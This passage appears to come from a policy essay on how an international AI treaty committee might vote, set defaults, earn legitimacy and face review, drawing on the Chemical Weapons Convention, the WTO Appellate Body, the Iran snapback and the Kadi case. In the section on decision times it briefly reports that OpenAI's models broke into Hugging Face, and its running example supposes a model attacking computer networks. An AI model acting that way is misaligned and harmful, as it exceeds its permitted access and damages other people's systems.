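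By a rough count, the square-root rule would give India and China together around a tenth of the power, far less than their share of the world's population. Penrose's argument for the rule assumes that citizens decide independently of one another and can instruct their governments. Both assumptions often fail, so the rule works better as a compromise between equal votes and votes by population than as an exact standard of fairness.

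### Do the indices ignore politics?

These calculations unrealistically treat every coalition as equally likely. If the United States and China never agreed, a council of only those two could never act, yet its calculated power to act would be 25 per cent. If eight members of the council of fifteen always followed one government's lead, that government would decide every vote despite its Banzhaf share of 6.7 per cent. The indices also leave out bargaining. For example, India was seeking a civil nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States when it voted to report Iran's nuclear programme.

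Researchers can account for rivalries between members when they calculate voting power. *Weighted simple games and the topology of simplicial complexes* (2022) recalculates the Security Council's Banzhaf shares assuming that two elected members refuse to vote together. Those two members' shares each fall from 1.65 to 1.50 per cent, while every other elected member's share rises to 2.06 per cent. Each permanent member's share falls from 16.7 to 16.1 per cent. A treaty drafter could do the same calculation for any rivalry that seemed likely to last.

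Defenders of the simpler calculation usually argue that rules outlast alliances. Russia and China voted to report Iran to the Security Council in 2006 and voted against doing so in 2026, while the Board's voting rule stayed the same. Negotiators who design a rule around current alliances may regret it, so they need to know how the rule divides power before anyone has taken sides. Coleman claimed that this kind of analysis can't predict behaviour by itself but is a useful input to predictions.

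That defence works best for the largest differences in power. A veto matters whatever members want, because no coalition can win without its holder, and Luxembourg's vote could never change the result, however the other five members felt about one another. Smaller differences are less reliable. An elected member of the Security Council has 1.65 per cent of the power or nearly three times as much, depending on how one treats abstentions, so negotiators would be unwise to give up anything valuable to gain a percentage point on an index.

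## What happens when members cannot agree, or have no time to?

A committee's default rule settles what happens when a proposal doesn't get enough votes, and it can matter more than the number of votes required. Suppose a council of fifteen needs ten votes to halt a training run. If every member tossed a coin, a halt would pass about 15 per cent of the time. Reducing the requirement to eight votes would raise the figure to 50 per cent. If the staff could instead order the halt, and it stood unless ten members voted to lift it, it would stand about 85 per cent of the time.

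Most committees can act only if enough members approve. In the running case, deadlock therefore favours the company, because its chips keep working while the members argue. If action goes ahead unless enough members stop it, deadlock favours whoever started the action, who isn't always on the cautious side. For example, a seabed mining plan that experts have recommended can pass with almost the whole council against it. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, a mid-sized training run can begin if the agency doesn't reply.

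### An inspection that is hard to stop

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party demand a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory. The requesting government sends its request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. If the request is in order, the Director-General starts preparing at once, and must warn the accused government at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country. The Council's discussions may not delay the inspectors. It has 12 hours to call off the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

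Calling off an inspection takes the votes of three quarters of all the Council's members, or 31 of 41, while an ordinary decision of substance takes 28. Any eleven members can therefore ensure that an inspection isn't called off by voting against the attempt to stop it, abstaining or staying away. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) cites a legal commentary that says the Council doesn't need consensus because possible violations require prompt decisions, which a few members could otherwise easily block.

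Even under this default, the accused government has up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them into the site, and it may shield sensitive equipment unrelated to the convention.

As far as the public record shows, no party has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. The OPCW (2018) recorded none for 2017, and in July 2025 the Director-General was still updating the Council on the Technical Secretariat's readiness to conduct one (OPCW, 2025). The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention in its first five years but never asked for an inspection. A government that asks may have to reveal intelligence, may face a request in return, and may end up clearing the accused if the inspectors find nothing. The threat of inspection could still have deterred violations without leaving any record of it.

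A strong default for when members cannot agree does little if every government would rather leave it to someone else to start the procedure. An AI treaty could let its own staff start it. Scher and colleagues propose a partial version of this, in which the council can consider an inspection on the basis of the technical body's analysis, without waiting for a government to complain.

### The World Trade Organization's missing judges

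Before 1995, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling, because adoption required a consensus that included the loser. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO), members adopt a ruling unless they all agree to reject it, a rule known as reverse consensus. Rejection would need the winner's agreement, so adoption is practically automatic, and members have never rejected a ruling this way.

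But members still appointed the seven judges of the Appellate Body, which heard appeals, by ordinary consensus. The United States began blocking all appointments in 2017. It complained that the judges missed deadlines, treated their earlier rulings as precedents and created obligations that governments had never accepted. Some other members shared parts of this criticism. An appeal needed three judges, and in December 2019 only one remained. That judge's term ended a year later. Members have since proposed more than eighty times to start filling the seats, but the United States has refused each time.

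A government that loses a WTO case can now appeal to a body with no judges, and the WTO's rules don't allow members to adopt the original ruling until the appeal is over. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after losing a case the European Union had brought over Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore. One country's refusal to fill a vacancy has given every losing government something close to its old power to block rulings. The EU, China and other members set up a substitute appeals procedure in 2020, but it covers only governments that have joined.

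The same weakness could affect the AI drafts. In the plan by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China must agree on a Director-General, who serves for four years. The draft has no rule for a vacancy, so if they can't agree on a successor, nobody may be able to use the office's emergency powers. Drafters could avoid this by keeping the old Director-General in office until a new one takes over, or by naming a deputy who fills the vacancy automatically.

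### Sanctions that nobody could veto

The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which lifted UN sanctions. The Western governments wanted the sanctions back if Iran broke its promises, but Russia or China could have vetoed a normal Security Council resolution to restore them. The negotiators therefore made the return of sanctions the default, in a procedure that became known as snapback.

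Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, any participating state could notify the Council of what it believed was significant non-performance. The Council then had thirty days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions on Iran lifted. If no member submitted a text within ten days, the Council's president had to submit one. If the Council didn't adopt the resolution, six earlier resolutions would apply again after the thirtieth day. A permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing the text, which Sedehi (2026) calls a reverse veto in *UN Sanctions on Iran*.

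Britain, France and Germany sent the notification on 28 August 2025. They cited Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium, which was more than forty times the agreed limit, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025). They also offered to postpone the deadline if Iran admitted inspectors, accounted for its most enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran and the nuclear agency agreed on inspections in September, but the agreement set no deadlines, and the three governments went ahead.

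South Korea, which held the presidency, put the text to a vote on 19 September. Four members voted in favour, nine voted against and two abstained (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same numbers a week later. Nobody needed to use the reverse veto, because both texts fell five votes short of the required nine. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT at the start of 28 September. If restoring them had required a new resolution, Russia or China could have vetoed it even with nine members in favour.

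Russia, China and Iran consider the snapback invalid. They argue that the three European governments skipped the deal's dispute procedure, which required the complaint to go through a joint commission and then the foreign ministers before reaching the Council. Sedehi notes that the Europeans began that procedure in 2020 but the commission never met, and that the Europeans had earlier used the same argument against Iran. The three objectors also say that the Europeans lost their rights under the deal by failing to deliver the promised economic benefits after the United States left it in 2018. The International Court of Justice has been reluctant to accept arguments of that kind.

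The British ambassador replied that the resolution required only a notification. The wording supports her, since the resolution only "encourages" participants to use the deal's dispute procedure. But under the deal, which is attached to the resolution, a complaint that has gone through that procedure is the basis for notifying the Council. The European reading seems stronger, though it is open to dispute. On the Russian and Chinese reading, the resolution expired on 18 October 2025 and the sanctions ended for good.

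The reversed default brought the sanctions back, but it didn't cover monitoring them. The committee that oversees the sanctions includes all fifteen Council members and decides by consensus. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) reports that in April China and Russia apparently blocked an update to the sanctions list and rejected the candidates for a panel of expert monitors. The Council also couldn't agree on a chair for the committee. It did hold a briefing in March, because no member can veto an agenda, which is a procedural matter, and eleven members outvoted Russia and China.

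The panel's mandate needed renewal by 26 September 2026. Eleven members voted for an American proposal to extend it, but Russia and China vetoed the proposal, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The panel had existed on paper for a year without ever having any members. The sanctions remain in force, at least for governments that accept the snapback, and France said it would study how to enforce them. One possibility is a monitoring team of willing countries outside the Council, like the one set up after Russia ended the expert panel on North Korea in 2024. The designers of a comparable AI rule would have to ensure that inspectors, money and appointments continue by default, as the order does.

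### Who benefits from deadlock under the AI drafts?

The two MIRI drafts use different defaults for different decisions.

| Decision | If Anyone Builds It, September 2025 | Scher and colleagues, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection | None without a majority of the council | None unless the United States and China both agree |
| Run between the two training limits | May start after thirty days without a reply, unless the agency extends the period | May not start until inspectors from both countries approve |
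| Emergency change to the limits | Ends after thirty days unless a majority of those voting keeps it | Ends after thirty days unless both countries keep it |
| Pause order | Stands until the agency lifts it | Stands until the technical body lifts it or either country vetoes it |

The November draft has much weaker safeguards around stopping a run than around starting one. If the company in the running example is American, the United States can cancel the pause alone. If the company is French, France cannot do this, but the United States or China could cancel the pause on France's behalf.

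Scher and colleagues say they modelled their inspections on the chemical weapons treaty but reversed its default, so a single objection from the United States or China can prevent an inspection. The accused government must also approve the inspectors, though the technical body would keep lists of acceptable people to save time. The host has 24 hours to open the site once the council has called for an inspection.

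In an emergency, both drafts let the Director-General change the training limits, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. The drafters presumably intended this power for tightening the rules, but neither text forbids loosening them. Raising a training limit for thirty days could do permanent damage. In that time, a thousand H100 chips running at half their rated speed can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to complete a run that both drafts ban. A treaty should allow the Director-General only to tighten the limits.

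Neither draft settles whether the Director-General can reissue the same emergency change after thirty days. Unlimited renewals would make this temporary power permanent. Under the November draft, a change might not even last thirty days, because each country can veto the technical body's decisions and the text doesn't clearly exempt emergency changes. If they aren't exempt, an American veto could cancel a stricter limit within an hour.

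### Should a government vote in its own case?

Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Security Council votes on settling it peacefully. The rule doesn't cover enforcement measures such as sanctions. Even within those limits, Council members have largely ignored it, partly by calling a conflict a "situation" instead of a "dispute". Lawyers usually cite 1960 as the last clear case of compliance, when Argentina abstained on its complaint that Israel had abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its own invasion of Ukraine. It is debatable whether Article 27(3) applied to that resolution, but the Council didn't stop Russia from voting.

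The chemical weapons treaty has a clearer rule, which bars both the accused government and the accuser from voting on whether to stop an inspection. Excluding the accuser matters for AI too, because a government whose own company competes with the one in the running example would gain from a halt even if the model were harmless.

Barring a member from voting can also make no difference. If a halt needs eight votes from a council of fifteen, barring the host government has the same effect as letting it vote no, because eight of the other fourteen members must still vote for the halt. The ban matters if the council counts only the votes cast, or if the host would otherwise have a veto. It also matters if the halt stands unless eight members vote to lift it, because the host can't then be one of the eight.

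The rule doesn't work in a council of two. If the United States couldn't vote on a pause at an American company, China would decide alone, which Washington would be unlikely to accept. If neither could vote, nobody would be left to decide. The council of fifteen could exclude both and still have thirteen members. A two-country treaty could instead suspend both vetoes for the first week of a pause and leave the order to the technical body during that week.

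### Decision times and training times

The table compares the time limits in these procedures with what a data centre can do in the same time. It assumes 10,000 H100 chips running at half their rated speed, which is a small cluster for a leading developer. The American company xAI had one ten times as large in 2024.

| Procedure | Time | Operations in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons council's chance to stop an inspection | 12 hours | 2.1 × 10²³ |
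| Opening a suspected AI site, Scher and colleagues | 24 hours | 4.3 × 10²³ |
| Explaining a suspected violation, same draft | 5 days | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Snapback of the Iran sanctions | 30 days | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| EU inquiry into OpenAI in 2026, with no formal investigation yet | Over 4 months | Over 5 × 10²⁵ |

The cluster would pass the 10²⁴ limit after about 56 hours. A five-day procedure could therefore begin and end after the damage was done, and even 12 hours may be too long if the model is already attacking something. OpenAI's models had already broken into Hugging Face when the company told the public in July 2026. No vote could have prevented the break-in unless someone had acted on earlier test results. This is a good reason to let the staff order a pause before the council meets.

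Speed makes mistakes more likely. A test may exaggerate what a model can do, or the staff may misread it, and a company that loses its lead because of a false alarm can't get it back. A simple calculation shows how much depends on that loss. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each chip, a week's pause on 10,000 chips costs about $3.4 million. Suppose that continuing would cause $1 billion of damage with probability p, and that the pause would prevent it. The pause is worthwhile if

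p × $1 billion > $3.4 million

so a risk of just over a third of one per cent is enough. But if the week also costs the company $300 million in lost business to a rival, the required risk rises to about 30 per cent. The company will naturally stress the second figure, and it bears the cost of a pause while other people would suffer most of the damage. Some of the lost business would also go to a competitor, so the loss to society would be smaller than the loss to the company.

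A Director-General under pressure from a powerful government could also abuse the role deliberately, by pausing that government's competitors or leaving its own developers alone. The chemical weapons treaty deals with bad-faith inspection requests partly afterwards, when its Council reviews whether the accuser abused the procedure and, if so, whether it should pay some of the costs. Scher and colleagues would limit inspections to twenty a year in any one country, though both council members could agree on more. Neither safeguard would compensate a developer for a wrongful pause, so an AI treaty might need a fund for that.

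The default could also change as the pause goes on. In the running case, the staff might stop the training at once, and the order would stand for a week unless ten council members voted to lift it, with the host and any government backing a direct rival unable to vote. That would give independent testers time to repeat the company's results. After a week, the pause would end unless eight members, having seen the evidence, voted to extend it.

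## What makes the committee's rulings legitimate?

Suppose the committee in the running case orders the halt, and the company's engineers are sure this is a mistake because they think the test exaggerated what the model can do. The company may stop anyway because it fears a fine, or because its government will cut the power. If the committee is legitimate, the company also has a moral reason to stop, even if the engineers are right about the test.

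*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of legitimacy. In the normative sense, an institution is legitimate if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalising those who break them. In the sociological sense, it is legitimate if people widely believe it has this right. When the US health department falsely claimed in 2025 that the World Health Organization could order lockdowns, it may have weakened Americans' belief in the organisation's right to rule, but it couldn't change what the organisation had a right to do.

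Buchanan and Keohane ask less of international bodies than philosophers usually ask of states. For a body to be legitimate, the people subject to its rules need a moral reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, but not a strict duty to obey. Buchanan and Keohane accept this lower standard partly because international bodies generally don't use force. An AI committee whose orders led national police to close a data centre would come closer to using force than most of the bodies they discuss, so it should probably meet a higher standard.

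Self-interest alone is not enough to hold a treaty committee together. A government whose companies are behind may support every halt the committee orders until one of those companies takes the lead. Its support is more likely to last if it also thinks the committee has a right to decide.

### Consent

The traditional argument for an international body's authority is that a state can bind itself by a promise, and that ratifying a treaty with a voting clause is such a promise.

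In *The Legitimacy of International Governance*, the international lawyer Bodansky (1999) argued that ratification gives only weak legitimacy to a body that keeps making new rules, because a government that ratifies a rule-making procedure has agreed to something much vaguer than a fixed list of duties. Until then, lawyers had mostly asked which environmental standards the world needed and how to make them effective. Bodansky expected legitimacy to become a central issue as decisions moved from national to international bodies.

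Buchanan and Keohane also question whether every state's promise can confer authority. Many governments violate their own citizens' rights and have no legitimacy to pass on, so the consent of states in general can't make a body legitimate. The consent of democracies counts for more. Buchanan and Keohane presume that a body is illegitimate if it lacks the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights, but they don't treat that consent as sufficient. A weak democracy that joins the World Trade Organization because staying out would hurt it too much has hardly made a free choice. Voters also have little influence over international officials, and democracies answer to their own citizens rather than to the foreigners their decisions affect.

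Defenders of state consent reply that it protects weak states from strong ones. Buchanan and Keohane answer that weak states are the majority in multilateral institutions and have more to fear from what strong states do outside them. This answer works fairly well for a council of fifteen with ten elected members, but it fails for a council of only the United States and China, where weak states have no votes.

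Consent also helps when states have unequal stakes. If every country has an equal vote, those with little at stake can outvote those with a lot. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, points out that a system of voluntary agreements avoids much of this problem, because each state can decide whether to join one. An AI treaty might leave states little of that freedom. Under the equity plan, outsiders that trained large models without permission would lose AI trade, and under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a country that left would have to give up its chip industry. A government facing those terms would be in much the same position as the weak democracy joining the World Trade Organization.

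### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

In place of consent alone, Buchanan and Keohane propose three criteria:

- **Minimal moral acceptability.** The body must not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of the least disputed human rights, such as physical security and subsistence.
- **Comparative benefit.** It must provide benefits that people couldn't otherwise get, and there must be no feasible alternative that would do significantly better.
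- **Institutional integrity.** Its conduct must broadly match its stated procedures and goals.

Their examples of poor integrity include the International Monetary Fund, which in the 1990s relaxed its lending conditions for countries with rich and powerful patrons. An AI committee would fail in the same way if it were strict with most developers but exempted its leading members' companies.

A body's legitimacy is also suspect if its procedures predictably defeat its purpose. Buchanan and Keohane apply this criticism to the UN Security Council, whose voting rules may prevent it from stopping atrocities. The criticism applies even more clearly to the November draft, which would let the United States or China cancel a pause at one of its own companies. The draft's council is meant to stop dangerous training runs, and this rule would leave it unable to stop many of the most likely ones.

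The body must also be accountable to the right people. Accountability requires standards, information about whether officials meet them, and some way to penalise officials who don't. The World Bank has long had all three, but it answers mainly to its biggest donors. Buchanan and Keohane therefore want outsiders to be able to challenge both the standards and who gets to apply them. The body must give public reasons for its most important decisions and allow critics time to respond. If it persistently withholds the information outsiders need to judge it, they may presume it is illegitimate.

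That presumption would be a problem for an AI committee, which would have good reasons to keep some information secret. If it published how the model in the running case broke into computer networks, criminals could copy the method. But it could publish the threshold, the votes and its reasons, and independent testers could confirm the result without describing the attack. Sharing everything with the American and Chinese governments, as the November draft requires, would not satisfy Buchanan and Keohane, because those two governments would be judging themselves.

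### Participation, results and the doubt about democracy

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf described two possible grounds for the European Union's authority. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) summarises them as democratic participation by the people and problem-solving for the people. Researchers often call these input and output legitimacy.

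An AI committee would find it hard to prove that its rulings had prevented harm. If it halted ten training runs and no disaster followed, its supporters would credit the halts, while its critics would say the models had been harmless. Independent laboratories could partly solve this by finishing tests of the halted models in secure conditions and publishing how many were dangerous. Legitimacy through participation is difficult for a different reason. Scharpf thought that people accept being outvoted only if they feel they belong to the same community as the majority, and he doubted that even Europeans felt this strongly enough.

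Robert Dahl, a leading theorist of democracy, doubted that international bodies could be democratic. In *Can International Organizations Be Democratic?* (1999), he argued from the premise that democracy requires citizens to have real control over decisions, through elections, public debate and adequate information. He observed that citizens seldom control foreign policy even in long-established democracies. They will probably have even less control over an international organisation, because it is more distant and covers many more people. Dahl wanted people to call such bodies bargaining systems run by officials and to count the loss of democratic control as a disadvantage, but he didn't conclude that governments should avoid them.

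Andrew Moravcsik argued in *Is there a 'Democratic Deficit' in World Politics?* (2004) that critics compare international bodies with an ideal that no country meets. Democracies leave many decisions to central banks, courts and technical agencies, partly to protect those decisions from short-term pressure. He argued that international organisations mostly do this kind of work and that national governments control them closely. If voters accept an independent central bank, they have no special reason to reject an international body with similar tasks and limits.

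Whether Moravcsik's reply applies to an AI committee depends on what the committee does. A halt of a few weeks, based on a threshold that legislatures approved in advance, is much like an aviation regulator grounding an unsafe aircraft. A decades-long ban on superhuman AI would be a choice about how societies develop, and few democracies would leave that to a technical agency. His defence of the European Union also relied on voters caring less about most of its work than about matters such as health care and pensions, which national governments still controlled. Voters might care a great deal about an AI committee that could stop a major industry.

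### Three AI committees, three sets of verdicts

| Account | United States and China only | Council of fifteen | Equity-weighted board |
|---|---|---|---|
| State consent | Strong for the two, thin for the other parties | Stronger, since any party can block an amendment | Strong for investors, weak for countries under trade pressure |
| Buchanan and Keohane | Doubtful, since each can protect its own companies | Most promising, if it publishes its reasons | Doubtful, since the board answers mainly to the United States |
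| Scharpf, participation | Two governments | Fifteen governments, ten of them elected by the parties | Mostly in proportion to money |
| Scharpf, results | Good if the two cooperate | Good if the leading AI powers obey | Good if the United States uses its majority well |
| Dahl | Not democratic | Not democratic | Not democratic |
| Moravcsik | Each checks the other, but nobody checks both | Several governments must agree | No check on the United States in ordinary decisions |

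The accounts differ most on the council of two. Someone who cares only about results could rank it first, since it includes the two countries that matter most and needs no one else's agreement, while someone who cares about participation would rank it last. The council of fifteen does well on most accounts, but it would produce few results if the United States or China ignored it.

Dahl's argument shows who would lose control if any of the three committees were created, though it doesn't rank the committees. American voters have some influence over the law that applies to an American developer, and they would give up part of it to any of these bodies. Kenyans have no such influence now, so even a small chance of a seat on the council of fifteen would be a gain for them. The council of two would leave them roughly where they are.

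### What raises public confidence?

Dellmuth and colleagues tested some of these ideas in a survey of about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in late 2016. Participants rated their confidence in the UN and the International Monetary Fund from 0 to 10. Six groups of about 820 people each first read a short favourable statement, for instance that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public, while a control group read none. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so differences in average confidence should reflect the statements.

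| Subject of the statement | Type | Rise in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | Performance | 0.528 |
| Efficient decision-making | Procedure | 0.460 |
| Open decision-making | Procedure | 0.425 |
| Equal sharing of benefits | Performance | 0.383 |
| Effective problem-solving | Performance | 0.368 |
| Equal say for members | Procedure | 0.256 |

All six effects were statistically significant. The three statements about performance raised confidence by 0.43 points on average and the three about procedure by 0.38, which suggests that both matter. An equal say had the smallest effect, and the effect of efficient decision-making was nearly twice as large.

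The public might still object to having no say. The experiment's statements were all positive, and people usually react more strongly to bad news. A Filipino who learned that the Philippines had no vote might lose more confidence than the participants gained from reading about equal votes. Dellmuth and colleagues also cite Tana Johnson's finding that organisations lose perceived legitimacy when they give major states such as the United States and Russia a special say.

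The results also varied by subject. For the International Monetary Fund, every statement except the one on equal say had a significant effect. For the UN's work on military conflict, only the two statements about democracy did, one on open decision-making and the other on democracy within countries. For climate change, none did, though each of these three tests used less data than the combined one. Most people would probably see a committee that halts dangerous models as a security body, so publishing its votes and reasons might raise confidence more than adding seats would.

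### Do binding powers put people off?

In *Towards a More Nuanced Understanding* (2017), Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi tested whether people object to international bodies with stronger powers. In February 2016 they surveyed 1,600 people in Germany and 1,600 in the United States about a "Global Climate Conference" of 190 countries. Each person read one of four versions, in which the conference decided either by consensus or by majority, and its decisions took effect either automatically or only after the national legislature approved them. Respondents then said whether the conference played an important role in society and whether it should continue to make decisions.

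The stronger powers made no significant difference on average to either answer. Anderson and colleagues conclude that governments have considerable room to give international bodies more authority, but their figures don't rule out a substantial negative effect. They compared the strongest version, which had majority votes and automatic effect, with the weakest. For Americans, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 13-point rise to a 5-point fall in the share who fully agreed that the conference played an important role. For Germans, it runs from a 3-point rise to a 15-point fall. A 15-point fall would matter a great deal to a government trying to ratify an AI treaty.

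Most people understood that the stronger powers would leave a country with less control, because decisions would take effect without its legislature. In both countries, people who thought their government would have no control saw the conference as less legitimate, whichever version they had read. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that opponents might attack an AI committee by convincing people that their country had lost all control, without needing to explain the committee's voting rule.

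Unlike the other groups, Americans who were extremely interested in international politics were more likely to want the conference to continue if it had the strongest powers. The estimated increase was between 13 and 70 points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The effect also didn't appear in their answers about the conference's role, so it may be due to chance.

Anderson and colleagues also asked people why they thought the conference was democratic or undemocratic. Of those who called it democratic, 65 per cent cited its voting rule. Those who called it undemocratic most often said that some participating countries were undemocratic, and next most often that business interests dominated the negotiations. An AI committee could face both complaints, since it would need China as a member and would need information from the developers.

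A larger survey found more direct support for binding decisions. In *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations* (2022), Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera studied people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States. In their Good Authority article, *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations*, they describe asking 7,610 people in 2019 to choose between imaginary versions of the UN that differed in nine features, including how members voted, who had a veto and which decisions were binding. They varied the features independently to see which ones people preferred.

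People supported binding decisions on important economic and environmental matters as well as on peace and security. The least popular option in all six countries was to make decisions binding only on members that accepted them voluntarily. On average, people wanted to give vetoes to more major countries rather than abolish them outright. Russians, Americans and Chinese tended to support their own countries' privileged position, while people in the other three countries disliked it. Opinions on other reforms also depended on whether people's own country would gain or lose influence.

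The participants had chosen to join online panels, and the researchers matched them to the population only by age, gender and region. Participants also gave up nothing by saying they supported a stronger UN. An American who approves of binding decisions in general might feel differently about one that stopped an American company while a Chinese rival caught up.

Later surveys show a similar willingness, with reservations. EJIL: Talk!'s *New Oxford/Dublin research* describes majority support worldwide for a democratic world government limited to global issues. Support averaged 75 per cent in countries that were not fully free and was lower in free countries, perhaps because people in free countries feared losing democratic rights. In a Rockefeller Foundation poll of over 36,300 people in 34 countries, respondents strongly supported more international cooperation but gave the UN and the International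 Monetary Fund largely failing grades (Shalal, 2025, *Poll shows huge support for global cooperation, but failing grades for UN*). People may like the idea of an international body more than the ones they know, so a new AI committee could start with some goodwill and lose it quickly.

None of these surveys covered an AI committee, and no published experiment appears to have tested how such a committee's seats or votes would affect public support. The experiments also provide little evidence about exclusion, because the organisations they described included the participants' own countries. The closest test for the council of two would be to ask people in Brazil or Kenya whether they would accept its orders.

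### What officials think of consensus

People who work with international organisations may judge them differently from the public. *Who performs better* (Panke, Polat and Hohlstein, 2022) uses a survey to compare 49 organisations on how well they seemed to solve problems and how legitimate their decisions seemed. Forethought says the survey was of people working at the organisations, and reports that organisations with consensus rules got lower ratings for solving problems. Forethought doesn't list consensus among the features that raised perceived legitimacy.

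Organisations with independent secretariats were rated better at solving problems, which gives some support to letting an AI agency's staff order the first pause. Organisations that gave outside groups access were seen as more legitimate, and those where diplomats had real discussions were rated higher on both legitimacy and problem-solving. These ratings are opinions about existing organisations, and consensus may not have caused the poor ratings of organisations that use it. Governments may insist on consensus for problems on which they disagree sharply, which are also the hardest to solve.

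Changing the voting rule alone may not end deadlock. *Decision-making in international organizations* measures how quickly organisations' output of decisions grows, and argues that the effect of majority voting depends on how much authority members delegate and whether outside groups have access. An AI committee that adopted majority voting but gave its staff little authority might speed up less than its designers hoped.

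### Can a small council earn the right to rule?

The case against a council of two, the United States and China, is that people should have some say in decisions that bind them. The council would restrict what every party could build, and its failures could put hospitals and power grids at risk anywhere. About four fifths of the world's people live in other countries, whose governments would have no vote. On this argument, the council would have no right to rule them, even if it had the power.

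The committee's defenders can reply that an institution earns authority by protecting people's most basic interests. If a catastrophe is likely, and only a small group can agree on how to prevent it, the excluded countries are better off with that group than with a more inclusive body that fails. A Kenyan hospital benefits if the committee stops an attack, even though Kenya had no vote.

Buchanan and Keohane offer a test of this reply. They accept that in extraordinary circumstances a body may be legitimate even if it fails one or two of their three criteria. This might be so if no alternative is feasible, the outcome without any institution would be grim enough, and the body has the resources and will to correct its faults.

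Anyone who shares MIRI's view of the danger can reasonably defend the council of two on the grounds that the alternative is grim. But other countries would have to rely heavily on two governments that gain power by declaring an emergency. An outside group, such as the UN's scientific panel, could regularly review whether the danger still justified the arrangement.

It is harder to show that no more inclusive council is feasible. The treaty needs both the United States and China, but other countries could still have votes. The need for speed doesn't rule this out either, if the agency's staff can order the first pause. The best argument for only two members is that the United States and China might refuse to join a larger council. If so, other countries would be accepting the council because they had no better choice, which is a reason to cooperate with it for now but not to make it permanent.

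The November draft is weakest on correcting its own faults, since it has no procedure for admitting a third member. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that states might periodically reaffirm the treaty that creates a body, and the parties could vote on this at the review conference held every three years under the draft. If they refused to reaffirm the council of two, its powers could pass to a larger council set out in advance in the treaty, while the existing limits on training stayed in force. The United States and China would have to agree to this at the start, because they would have little reason to share their votes once they controlled the council.

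## Who can review or overturn a ruling?

If the committee halts a training run because of a faulty test, the company needs a way to get the order lifted. Its government may not help, because it agrees with the halt or doesn't want a quarrel over one firm. Courts in many countries expect officials who stop someone's business to give notice, state their reasons and hold a hearing. They also expect that an independent judge can review the decision and provide a remedy if it was wrong.

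The standard of review is how closely the judge checks a ruling. Under the lightest standard, the judge asks only whether the officials followed the procedure, for instance whether the agency's staff ran the test that the treaty requires. Under a stricter standard, the judge asks whether a reasonable person could have read the results as dangerous. Under the strictest, the judge decides afresh whether the model is dangerous, which takes longest and requires expert advice.

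### The Kadi case

On 17 October 2001, at the request of the United States, a UN Security Council committee added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its list of people linked to Osama bin Laden. Every UN member then had to freeze Kadi's assets, and the European Union did so by regulation. Nobody showed him the evidence or gave him a hearing, and no court had authority over the committee.

Kadi sued in the EU's courts. In 2005 the lower court held that it had almost no power to review a measure that carried out a Security Council decision. The Court of Justice disagreed in September 2008 and annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi, because the EU had told him nothing about the case against him, so he couldn't answer it. The judges left the freeze in place for three months so that the EU could correct the fault.

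The European Commission obtained a summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi, considered his reply and kept his assets frozen. Diritti Comparati's *Kadi II, or the happy ending of K's trial* recounts that the lower court found this procedure superficial because Kadi had still seen none of the evidence, and annulled the new regulation too. The Commission, the Council of the EU and the United Kingdom appealed with the support of thirteen member states, and lost in July 2013.

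The 2013 judgment, available on the legal database BAILII, requires the authority to show that its reasons are sound, so the person on the list doesn't have to disprove them. At least one reason must be specific, supported by evidence and enough on its own to justify the freeze. The authority can't withhold evidence from the judges because it is secret, and the judges decide whether the person may see it too or should get a summary. If the authority doesn't produce the evidence, the judges disregard any reason that the remaining material can't support.

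The Commission had no evidence to produce, because the UN committee had given it only the summary. One allegation concerned firms in Albania but didn't name them. The other four were specific but unsupported. According to one, a charity that Kadi had helped to found became part of al-Qaeda in June 2001. Kadi submitted documents to show that it had stopped operating by 1998. The Commission replied that the charity could have joined anyway, since it still existed as a legal entity.

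The final judgment made little practical difference to Kadi. FDD's *Europe's Top Court Rejects Sanctions Against Saudi Businessman* (2013) notes that the UN had lifted its own restrictions in 2012, after about eleven years.

### Were the committee's rulings still final?

The EU's judges reviewed only the EU regulation, so the UN listing remained valid in international law. If the UN had kept Kadi on its list, EU governments would have had to either disobey their own court or breach the UN Charter. The committee's rulings were still final between governments, but the committee could no longer count on European banks to enforce them.

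The Security Council had already changed its procedure in December 2009, fifteen months after the first judgment. It created an Ombudsperson, an independent official who examines requests to leave the al-Qaeda list. According to the UN, the Ombudsperson gathers information from the applicant and from governments, then sends the committee a report with a recommendation. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless all fifteen committee members reject it or one of them refers the matter to the Security Council. Previously, a single government could keep someone on the list by objecting.

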